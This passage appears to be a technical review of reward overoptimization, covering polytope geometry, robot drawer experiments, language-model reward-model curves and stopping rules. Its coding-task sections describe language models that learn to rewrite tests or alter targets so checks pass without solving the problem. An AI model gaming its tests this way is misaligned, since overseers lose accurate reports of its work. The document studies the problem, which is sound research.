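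These results don't refute the reply, because near the end of a path the true return can fall a long way while the proxy barely changes, as in the three-reply triangle. But finer control and better information also let a policy do things it could not do before, which changes which part of the polytope it can reach as well as how far it travels.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the correlation between the two rewards predicts the amount of overoptimization. They computed it over 30 episodes, once for a policy very early in training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no overoptimization, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. This ordering gives the quantity claim some support, although a correlation across episodes is not the projected angle.

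In between, the correlation was less useful. Some policies overoptimized even though the correlation was strongly positive, and it often stayed positive after training. Under the exponential tilt, a positive correlation would mean the true return was still rising. One likely reason for the mismatch is that some of the correlation comes from luck. For example, a fast-spreading outbreak lowers both rewards whatever the policy does.

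In the last experiment in their paper, Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flag large differences. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is chance. For the remedy claim, this means that distance from a trusted policy is not a reliable warning sign by itself. The polytope rule also uses the proxy return gained per unit of distance, which these detectors don't measure.

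### Robots that open the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies using reward models that score camera images. In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The proxy is a reward model called Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. The simulator's record of the drawer positions gives the true outcome.

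The diffusion policy produces movements by removing noise from a random signal in several steps. Luo and colleagues trained all 252 million parameters of its denoising network with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run, then tested the policy on 512 episodes. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open.

The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. Whether the true reward fell depends on the penalty for opening the wrong drawer. The last column gives the penalty at which training would leave the true reward unchanged. It is a multiple of the value of a success, and other failures count as zero.

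| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 8 | +10.0 | +10.2 | 0.98 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | 0.51 |
| Actual opening of the middle drawer | 8 | +14.5 | +1.9 | 7.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset in the images | 3 | +14.1 | +1.9 | 7.4 |

Every reward in the table improved the policy if the designer cares only about success. But if opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, training on Robometer produced no net improvement, and training on RoboReward-8B made the policy worse. Wrong-drawer failures also increased on a physical robot, from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the actual drawer opening.

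The change was gradual. In five runs from a different starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. The policy already opened the wrong drawer often, so training could reinforce this behavior without the policy first having to discover it by chance. Stopping earlier would have reduced both the rise in failures and the gain in success.

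These runs also fit the looser version of the mechanism claim. Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after training. Among episodes that had first failed in ways other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, so training was still mostly removing behaviour that both rewards score badly. Because the proxy overrated something the starting policy already did in about one episode in seven, Gao and colleagues' favoured explanation, errors on unusual behaviour, doesn't seem necessary here.

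### A robot policy with 24 options

If training continued, eventually no other failures would remain, and the proxy could then rise only if success fell. Luo and colleagues came close to this situation in a smaller experiment, where they froze the network and trained only a selector that chooses one of 24 fixed noise sequences at the start of each episode. In the drawer task, every episode starts from the same scene, so the problem is a single choice among 24 options. The polytope is a simplex with 24 corners, and the selector can reach every point in its interior.

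In all five runs on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures became the most common outcome. In one run, they rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Success was lower at the end of every run, though in two the fall was within the margin of error. On average, the trained selectors were 2.07 nats from uniform, about as far as a selector that chooses evenly among three of the 24 sequences. Luo and colleagues report success only before and after training, so it isn't clear whether success rose before it fell.

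Across 26 comparisons from 20 selector runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between the changes predicted by the exponential tilt and the measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Each prediction uses the gain in proxy reward from the actual run, so it describes how the policy will behave at a given proxy reward, but not when training will reach that reward.

For the fully trained networks, Luo and colleagues used a simpler check. In the drawer task, it predicts that wrong-drawer failures will become more common if the average proxy score of those failures is higher than the average across all the starting policy's episodes. The check, with a variant for a second task, was right in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Robometer ranked a success above a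 failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

This is good evidence that a measure of proxy error can predict the direction of change. The successful measure weights each behaviour by how often the starting policy produces it, as the covariance formula for the tilt does, so it differs from the projected angle. It predicts the size of the change less reliably. With a proxy that multiplied Robometer's score by that of a trained success classifier, the tilt predicted a 27.7-point gain in success for the full network, but the actual gain was 15.5 points.

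The angle itself would be easy to test on the 24-option selector. Since the selector starts out uniform, the cosine of the projected angle is the correlation across the 24 sequences between average proxy score and success rate. Luo and colleagues already estimated both quantities from an average of 19 to 40 episodes per sequence. The same data would be enough for a first trial of the stopping rule.

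### When shared parameters prevent a fall

In the second task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gives higher scores when the stacked cube comes from one of the two positions. When a slightly different red decoy occupied that position, training on Robometer raised the share of episodes in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, that share fell from 18% to zero.

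They also ran three control runs with the decoy in the favoured position, using a reward that only rendered the same final scenes a second time. The number of correct stacks fell from 24 of 128 to 1 in two runs and rose to 29 in the third. A fully trained network can therefore lose nearly all its success on the true task when the proxy scores a common failure above a success.

The last variant shows the effect of function approximation. Luo and colleagues kept the decoy in the favoured position but used the red decoy in some episodes and a blue one, which Robometer scores much lower, in others. A policy that could respond to each decoy separately, as the full polytope allows, should have learned to stack the red one. Instead, wrong-cube stacks disappeared for both colours in all five runs. Luo and colleagues had predicted this, because the policy makes the same choice of position for both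 decoys and the low scores for blue outweigh the high scores for red.

In the politeness example, shared parameters lowered the true return, but here they protected the policy from an error in the proxy.

### Exploits in coding tasks

The true reward in coding tasks is often hard to measure, because a program can pass its tests without being correct. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives one file with numbers and a target, and another that tests its answer. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle.

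Khalifa and colleagues trained eight language models this way, and only two learned to exploit the proxy. They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 answers from a stronger model and trained them on the proxy again. Fewer than 200 of those answers, about 1.2%, contained an exploit. Several models now learned to exploit the proxy, and one did so in 96% of its final answers. When they removed the exploits from that model's fine-tuning data, it almost never exploited the proxy, and its true reward reached about 0.78. The puzzles and both rewards were the same, so the difference came from the starting policy.

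Susceptibility to cheating did not depend on size alone. Two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, but another with 8 billion almost never cheated. The two models that cheated without fine-tuning had 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Some models' true reward levelled off before they switched to exploits, which fits the idea that shared improvements had run out. Others abandoned correct solutions they had already learned. The polytope model does not easily explain the second pattern, because an exploit and a correct solution get the same proxy reward. If each whole answer is one action, steepest ascent and the tilt only move probability away from answers that fail the test, so they never lower the share of correct solutions. For a model that starts with 20% correct solutions, 1% exploits and 79% failures, the tilt approaches 95% correct solutions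 and 5% exploits.

A likelier cause is the way neural policies learn. The same edit to the test file works for every puzzle, whereas each puzzle needs its own solution. Reinforcing the exploit on one puzzle therefore probably makes it more common on all of them. Once exploits are common, ordinary policy gradient can widen the gap, because it favours the more frequent of two equally rewarded responses. For example, if a policy had only three possible responses, with probabilities of 70% for the exploit, 20% for the correct solution and 10% for the failure, the next update would make the correct solution less likely. Unless the small extra reward for formatting favoured exploits, this is the clearest case here of a fall in true reward that the polytope doesn't explain.

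### When exploits take over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In some runs the model could supply its own test function, and in others it could write code that handled only the example tests in the prompt. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were exploits.

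The starting rate of exploits did not determine the onset. Some models that began with more exploits took longer to reach it, and repeated runs with the same settings had different onsets. More samples per problem could bring the onset forward, as expected if an exploit must be sampled before training can reinforce it. Four problem orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four baseline orderings. Reordering changes neither the polytope nor the rewards for the full set of problems, so the projected angle can't predict this delay. It might still predict the true return at a given proxy return.

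The simulator tracks the shares of correct answers, exploits and other answers for each problem, and learns how reinforcing an answer to one problem changes the answers to others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The simulator needed the larger model's starting behaviour but no data from its training. For these two sizes, much of the effect of capacity on the onset may therefore come from the policy's starting behaviour.

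Exploits can also take over after a period of honest improvement. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang describe coding models that tried to rewrite the tests in roughly the first ten steps but earned no reward from it. The models turned to solving the problems, then found a rewrite that worked, and exploits dominated from about step 25. The timing suggests that finding a working exploit mattered at least as much as any shortage of honest improvements.

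Models don't always learn to use an available exploit quickly. EleutherAI, a research organization, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to use the exploits unless the prompt asked the models to look for them.

Less detail is available about onset in AI companies' large training runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as part of the evidence that reinforcement learning can discover initially rare exploits and rapidly amplify them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited the training environments before the run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. Some environments had broken tasks, and others leaked the answer, for instance through the code's saved history. Each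 fix to the scoring or the environment can change the proxy or the polytope, so no single projected angle describes the whole run.

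## Overoptimization curves of language-model reward models

Studies of language-model reward models give the most detailed evidence on the shape claim. They plot true reward against distance from the reference policy and fit formulas to the curves. Later studies followed the approach Gao and colleagues used in 2022, but varied the training method, the amount of preference data and the number of training rounds.

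### The 2022 baseline

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as the gold reward model. They built 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and used the rest for validation. They then raised the proxy score of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. All scores were shifted so that the starting policy's average score is zero.

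The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL as the measure of distance, two formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the exponent of the exponential tilt.

The best-of-n formula has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement-learning formula has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The rest of the table follows by substitution.

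| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak score reached at a quarter of the peak's KL | 75% | 85% |
| Share left at four times the peak's KL | 0% | 61% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

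The percentages in the table are the same for every proxy. Rescaling each curve by its own peak turns all the best-of-n curves into one parabola and makes all the reinforcement-learning curves coincide with each other. A fitted curve therefore contains only two numbers, the location and height of its peak, which provide little information for testing a theory of the mechanism.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the range of n suggests, since d grows by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

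Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all proxy sizes, so β alone determined the peak. To illustrate with made-up values, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the starting point. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, whereas the square-root law for the early gain gives a finite slope even for a perfect proxy. Curves with the same α also cross at d = 1, where log d is zero, and below that distance the formula gives worse proxies a higher gold score. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the initial slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse.

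More preference data also raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The number of distinct comparisons mattered more than the number of passes over them. With 2,000 comparisons, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, both close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

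### What the gold score leaves out

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, the selected answer's proxy score never fell, but its gold score moved up and down:

| n | Selected answer | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.52 |
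| 10 | A sponge | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.55 |

The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. Because gold models make mistakes too, a policy can overoptimize the gold score itself, which would look like improvement in these experiments. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), trained on human preferences about summaries and assistant answers, had a validation accuracy of 75.2%. Some of its disagreements with the human choices are probably due to noise in those choices.

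The later studies share this limitation because they also use a model as the judge. The curves are good evidence that optimizing for one model's scores eventually lowers the scores another gives, but weaker evidence about where human satisfaction would peak.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that never train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the reference policy. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the reward that would make a policy π optimal is, up to a constant for each prompt,

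implicit reward = λ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

DPO adjusts the policy directly so that this implicit reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ for each method. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL penalty, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

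The reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about equally well. *RePO* (2025) goes further and replaces √KL with the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, which is not a distance from the reference policy.

DPO also shows the rise and fall, but it is hard to fit into the polytope model because it has no fixed proxy reward. Its implicit reward changes with every update, and each policy along the way is already optimal for its own implicit reward. There is therefore no single angle between proxy and true reward, and no path of steepest ascent for a fixed proxy.

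Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss function that very different policies can minimize. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data consist of one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the new policy gives A and B half the probability each or gives nearly all of it to C, which nobody has evaluated, and splits the rest equally between A and B.

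In a small artificial problem with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability from the sequences in the pair to sequences outside the data. This supports the explanation, although the problem is far simpler than writing summaries.

### How the peak grows with preference data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had varied M but found no clean formula for its effect.

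The new experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n and the exponential tilt to these fixed pools. They did not train a policy, so the experiment did not test the effects of shared parameters or imperfect optimizers.

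For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any level of optimization. (If the gold score was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded value understates the true peak.) This peak gain closely followed

peak gain = a + b√(log M)

with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. A straight line in M fit much worse, with R² of about 0.5.

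The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. As the number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total change. A formula with log M instead of √(log M) fit slightly better in two of the ten combinations. The square root fit significantly better in the four with larger proxies and noise-free labels.

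The number of prompts and the number of training updates also changed with M. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the formula may partly describe the benefit of more varied prompts. They trained the proxy in one pass with batches of 600, so it received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The earlier finding that repeated passes hardly helped suggests that data matter more than updates, but it comes from different models.

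The formula comes from a simple theory of selection in which each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the designer learns about the rewards only through M comparisons. Two separate limits then apply to the gain.

The KL budget K sets the first limit. No policy within the budget can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, even if the designer knows every reward.

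The second limit comes from the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than choosing the best of 2M draws. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which gives a limit of about σ√(2 log 2M). The full theory also includes a factor for the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

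Aouad and colleagues show that a designer can come close to these limits. If the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they determine the complete ranking. The best response is worth about σ√(log 2M), within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

This theory explains why the peak rises slowly with M, but not why the gold score falls after the peak. In the proof, each response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so more optimization can't lower it, and the curve would rise and level off. A fall requires a proxy worse than this ideal, for instance one that gives confident high scores to responses unlike any in its training data.

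### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If unfamiliar responses cause the fall, retraining the proxy on the policy's latest responses should help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy learned from the labels. PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy on that proxy for 6,000 steps.

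In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if training restarted from the original reference policy each time. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

Training each proxy on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, that proxy had four times as much data as the first one, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source. A proxy trained only on the latest round had no more data than the first one and also prevented the collapse, so the source of the data mattered as well as the amount.

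Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed during training. The difference shrank as the policy's responses became more like the proxy's training data, then grew again at high KL. One would expect this if the proxy is least reliable on unfamiliar responses. The projected angle is fixed for each pair of rewards, so it can't show this pattern.

Gao and colleagues had used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gains add up to

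k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit is βd log k. The second, third and fourth rounds add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times βd, so the formula also predicts diminishing returns.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues doesn't cleanly test this estimate. In the version closest to the formula, each round continued from the previous policy, and the gold score did not recover after overoptimization in the early rounds. But the formula assumes that each round stops after a fraction of the total distance, whereas training in these rounds continued well past the peak.

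### How the curves compare with the geometry

The initial rise is consistent with the polytope model but is only weak evidence for it, because other theories also predict an early rise if responses that score higher on the proxy tend to be better.

Steepest ascent has sharp turns, while the measured curves are smooth. This looks like a conflict, but averaging over prompts can hide the turns. Suppose that for each prompt the gold score rises by 1 per unit of d until the path reaches a face, then falls by 1 per unit. Suppose also that these turning points are spread evenly between d = 0 and d = 3. At distance d, a share d/3 of the prompts have turned, so the average slope is 1 − 2d/3, and the average gold score is

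d(1 − d/3)

This is exactly the best-of-n formula, with α = 1 and β = 1/3. If the turning points are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average has the form of the reinforcement-learning formula, apart from a small constant. So the smoothness of the measured curves is not evidence against the geometry.

The geometry also suggests that larger proxies should peak later if they are at a smaller angle to the gold reward, but none of these studies measured the angle. Validation loss is a simpler quantity and might predict the peak just as well, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data.

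The constant α in reinforcement learning is harder to explain. A smaller angle should make the early rise steeper as well as the peak later, but the fitted curves differ only in β. The angles may all have been small enough to have little effect on the early rise, since the cosine is 0.98 at 10 degrees and still 0.91 at 25 degrees. The formula is also unreliable at small distances, where the difference would be clearest.

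Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The polytope model has no policy parameters, so this result is some evidence for it, unlike the capacity effects in the traffic and COVID simulators. But comparing only two sizes is a weak test. Both policies also learned from the same human demonstrations, so they may have produced similar responses and run into the same errors in the proxy.

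Rafailov and colleagues found that model size strongly affects overoptimization. Their smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because in these methods the policy also defines the implicit reward, so changing the policy's size also changes the proxy.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL and found that reinforcement learning with PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The exponential tilt gives the highest proxy return for any given KL, so much of PPO's KL must have come from changes that did little to raise the proxy return. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached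 a higher peak gold score.

The polytope's geometry alone doesn't guarantee this similarity, though it seems natural in a model where proxy return measures progress toward the best corner. Two methods give similar curves only if they take similar paths, and the polytope doesn't determine which path an optimizer takes. In the triangle of flattering, honest and blank replies, policies with a proxy return of 0.91 can have any true return from 0.18 to 0.56. At that proxy return, steepest ascent has a true return of 0.56, the tilt about 0.46 and best-of-3 0.40.

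The fitted formulas and the polytope model differ most clearly at the end of the curve. Both formulas fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues describe the β term as leading to an unbounded loss. In a finite polytope, true return can't fall below that of the worst policy, so the curve has to level off, at the latest when the policy always gives the response the proxy scores highest. The GPT-4 win rates are also bounded, since they can't fall below zero.

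Best-of-n experiments haven't come close to that point. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses moves a policy about 10 nats from the reference policy. A policy that always gave one particular 100-token response would be about 100 nats away if the reference policy gave each token a probability of about 37%. The formulas can therefore be accurate over the measured range but wrong about the limit.

### Other explanations of the same curve

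Several other theories predict parts of the curve, and some predict its exact shape. The best-of-n formula, for example, also follows from a model without any faces. Suppose proxy scores under the reference policy are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and responses with proxy score z have an average gold reward of az − cz². High scores then overstate quality more and more. Tilting the policy until its average proxy score is t costs t²/2 nats, so t = √2 × d. The average gold reward changes by

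at − ct² = d(√2 × a − 2c × d)

which is again d(α − βd). In this model, no response ever loses all its probability, and the fall comes entirely from the way the proxy's error grows with its score. The earlier calculation got the same parabola from sharp turns at the faces of a polytope. A perfect fit to this formula would therefore be no reason to prefer either mechanism.

The simplest rival is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent normal error, and the gold reward is also normal. Gao and colleagues show that raising the proxy by one point then raises the gold reward by

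Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

points on average. If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The gold score lags behind the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise can explain the gap between the two scores but not the decline.

Noise with more extreme values can cause a decline in true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, in which very large values are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed ones. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward of the best policy rise without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy. When Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models, the errors appeared to be light-tailed, which is evidence against heavy-tailed errors as the explanation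 for declines with current proxies.

Independent noise also can't push the average true reward below its starting level under best-of-n or the tilt. Both methods favour responses with higher proxy scores, so if the error doesn't depend on quality, a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. A gold score below that of the starting policy would therefore rule out independent noise as the whole explanation. The negative scores in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment would be an example if their starting policy scored zero or more.

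A proxy can also omit features that matter, as in a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). Gao and colleagues point to this model, which produced very similar curves in toy problems. For example, suppose an answer has room for 100 words, and the proxy rewards explanation but ignores examples. Training first replaces filler with explanation, which improves the answer. Once the filler is gone, adding explanation means cutting examples, which may make the answer worse.

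This example is close to the polytope mechanism, since the true reward starts to fall once no filler is left. The two explanations are probably best seen as versions of the same idea, one about the features of an answer and the other about the frequencies of whole behaviours. Evidence that omitted features matter would not count against the geometric explanation.

Rafailov and colleagues directly examined one feature, summary length. Smaller models' implicit rewards depended more on it. But adjusting the training for length did not remove overoptimization, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

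The remaining explanation is that the proxy makes errors on responses outside its training data, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the fall. This explanation has the best direct support for these language-model experiments, because Wolf and colleagues prevented the collapse by changing the source of the training data without adding more. It need not hold everywhere, since the proxy in the robot experiments overrated a failure that was already common before training.

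| Explanation | Does true reward fall after its peak? | Can it end below its starting level? |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of the polytope | Yes, if the path turns away from the true reward | Yes |
| Independent light-tailed noise | No | No |
| Independent heavy-tailed noise | It can | No |
| Omitted features | Yes, if features compete for limited space | Yes |
| Errors outside the training data | Yes | Yes |
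| Gaussian selection with an ideal proxy | No, it levels off | No |

Errors on unfamiliar responses and the faces of the polytope can also cause overoptimization together. Karwowski and colleagues describe optimization against a learned reward as a shift away from the data on which the reward is accurate. Such errors could explain why the proxy points in the wrong direction, while the polytope explains when optimizing the proxy starts to lower the true reward. The problem with 1,001 replies is an example, since the proxy's only error there is on one rare reply.

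Average gold and proxy scores can't separate the two contributions. The covariance test for the exponential tilt could help, since it uses scores for individual responses at several points along the curve.

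## Measuring proxy error and stopping in time for large policies

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that lets a designer stop training before the true reward falls, without knowing what would cause the fall. The rule needs only the distance the policy has moved and a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Both can be computed in a small tabular environment, but they are hard to estimate for a language model, where the plain projected angle is also the wrong quantity to use.

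### Approximation and generalization

A commenter on the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues, identified by later readers in the thread as John Wentworth, objects that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". He argues that a proxy which is nearly right everywhere does little harm. If it differs from the true utility by at most ε for every outcome, it can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε.

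In Wentworth's examples, the proxy stops tracking the goal once people respond to it. The British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes. Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they produced made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

The theorem behind the stopping rule allows large errors on individual responses, so the objection does not refute it. In the problem with 1,001 replies, the proxy overrates one reply by more than the whole range of the true reward. Wentworth's 2ε limit gives no useful guarantee there, but the angle is only 4 degrees, and the rule stops in the right place when given that bound. However, a designer has no obvious way to learn the angle. In the snake example, data from before the bounty wouldn't show how badly the bounty fails once snake farms exist.

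Oliver Hayman, a co-author of the paper, largely accepted this point. He replied that the angle compares rewards as if every state and action were equally common, while people judge a proxy by the behaviour they actually see. Two rewards can agree on that behaviour and still have a large angle between them, and he thinks this happens in many cases of Goodhart's law. He defended the uniform weighting, saying that it follows from the mathematics and requires the rewards to agree across most states and actions. He also conceded that many of the numbers in the method are hard to approximate.

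Another reader raised the opposite problem, that the angle between two rewards could be small because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, even if they disagree on the few likely ones. For language models, this problem is severe enough to make the plain angle useless.

### Why the plain angle fails

To find the distance, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the occupancy measure from sampled episodes, which they warn may be expensive and noisy, or solving a system of linear equations for it. The system has one unknown for each state and action, so 102 for the thermostat and about 10^470 for a language model that answers a single prompt with 100 tokens. (Their printed formula omits the discount factor. Without it, the system has no unique solution if episodes never end.)

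They suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or by comparing the proxy directly with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. But if the responses were drawn uniformly, almost all of the ones the expert scored would be gibberish.

Suppose there are N possible responses, and the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over m of them. Suppose also that the proxy scores have the same mean and the same variance v inside and outside this familiar group. The first small step along the exponential tilt changes the probability of each familiar response in proportion to its proxy score minus the average, and leaves the other responses at zero. The dot product of this step with the projected proxy is mv, and their lengths are √(mv) and √(Nv). The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

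mv / (√(mv) × √(Nv)) = √(m/N)

The rule halts when this cosine is below sin θ, where θ is the designer's bound on the angle. If one response in 10,000 is familiar, the cosine is 0.01, so the rule stops before the first step unless θ is under 0.6 degrees. If the reference policy typically gives each token a probability of about 37%, roughly 10^43 of the 10^470 possible 100-token answers are familiar, and θ would have to be below about 10^−212 degrees.

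The rule blocks training for a good reason. A bound of 2 degrees can't rule out a true reward that agrees with the proxy on every unfamiliar response and is its exact opposite on every familiar one. If one response in 10,000 is familiar, the angle between these two rewards is only 1.1 degrees. Training on the proxy would then make the model's actual answers worse from the start.

### Weighting by the reference policy

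The solution is to weight each response by how often the reference policy gives it. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of response y. Over responses from the reference policy, w has an average of 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y)

The gain in any reward R is then a covariance under the reference policy:

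J(π) − J(π_ref) = Cov(w, R)

Let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, ρ their correlation, and g the proxy gain divided by σ1. The true reward splits into a part that the proxy predicts and an error e, which has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy:

(R0 − J0)/σ0 = ρ × (R1 − J1)/σ1 + √(1 − ρ²) × e

Taking the covariance of both sides with w gives the true gain. The predicted part contributes ρg. The covariance of w and e can't be below −√χ², because a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

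true gain/σ0 ≥ ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

This bound can be tightened. Movement along the proxy already uses up g² of the variance of w, which leaves only χ² − g² to move along the error:

true gain/σ0 ≥ ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

The second bound is the exact worst case for a given ρ and has the same form as the worst-case formula in Proposition 4. It is positive when g/√χ² is greater than √(1 − ρ²), which is the test from Theorem 1 with ρ in place of cos θ and √χ² in place of the distance.

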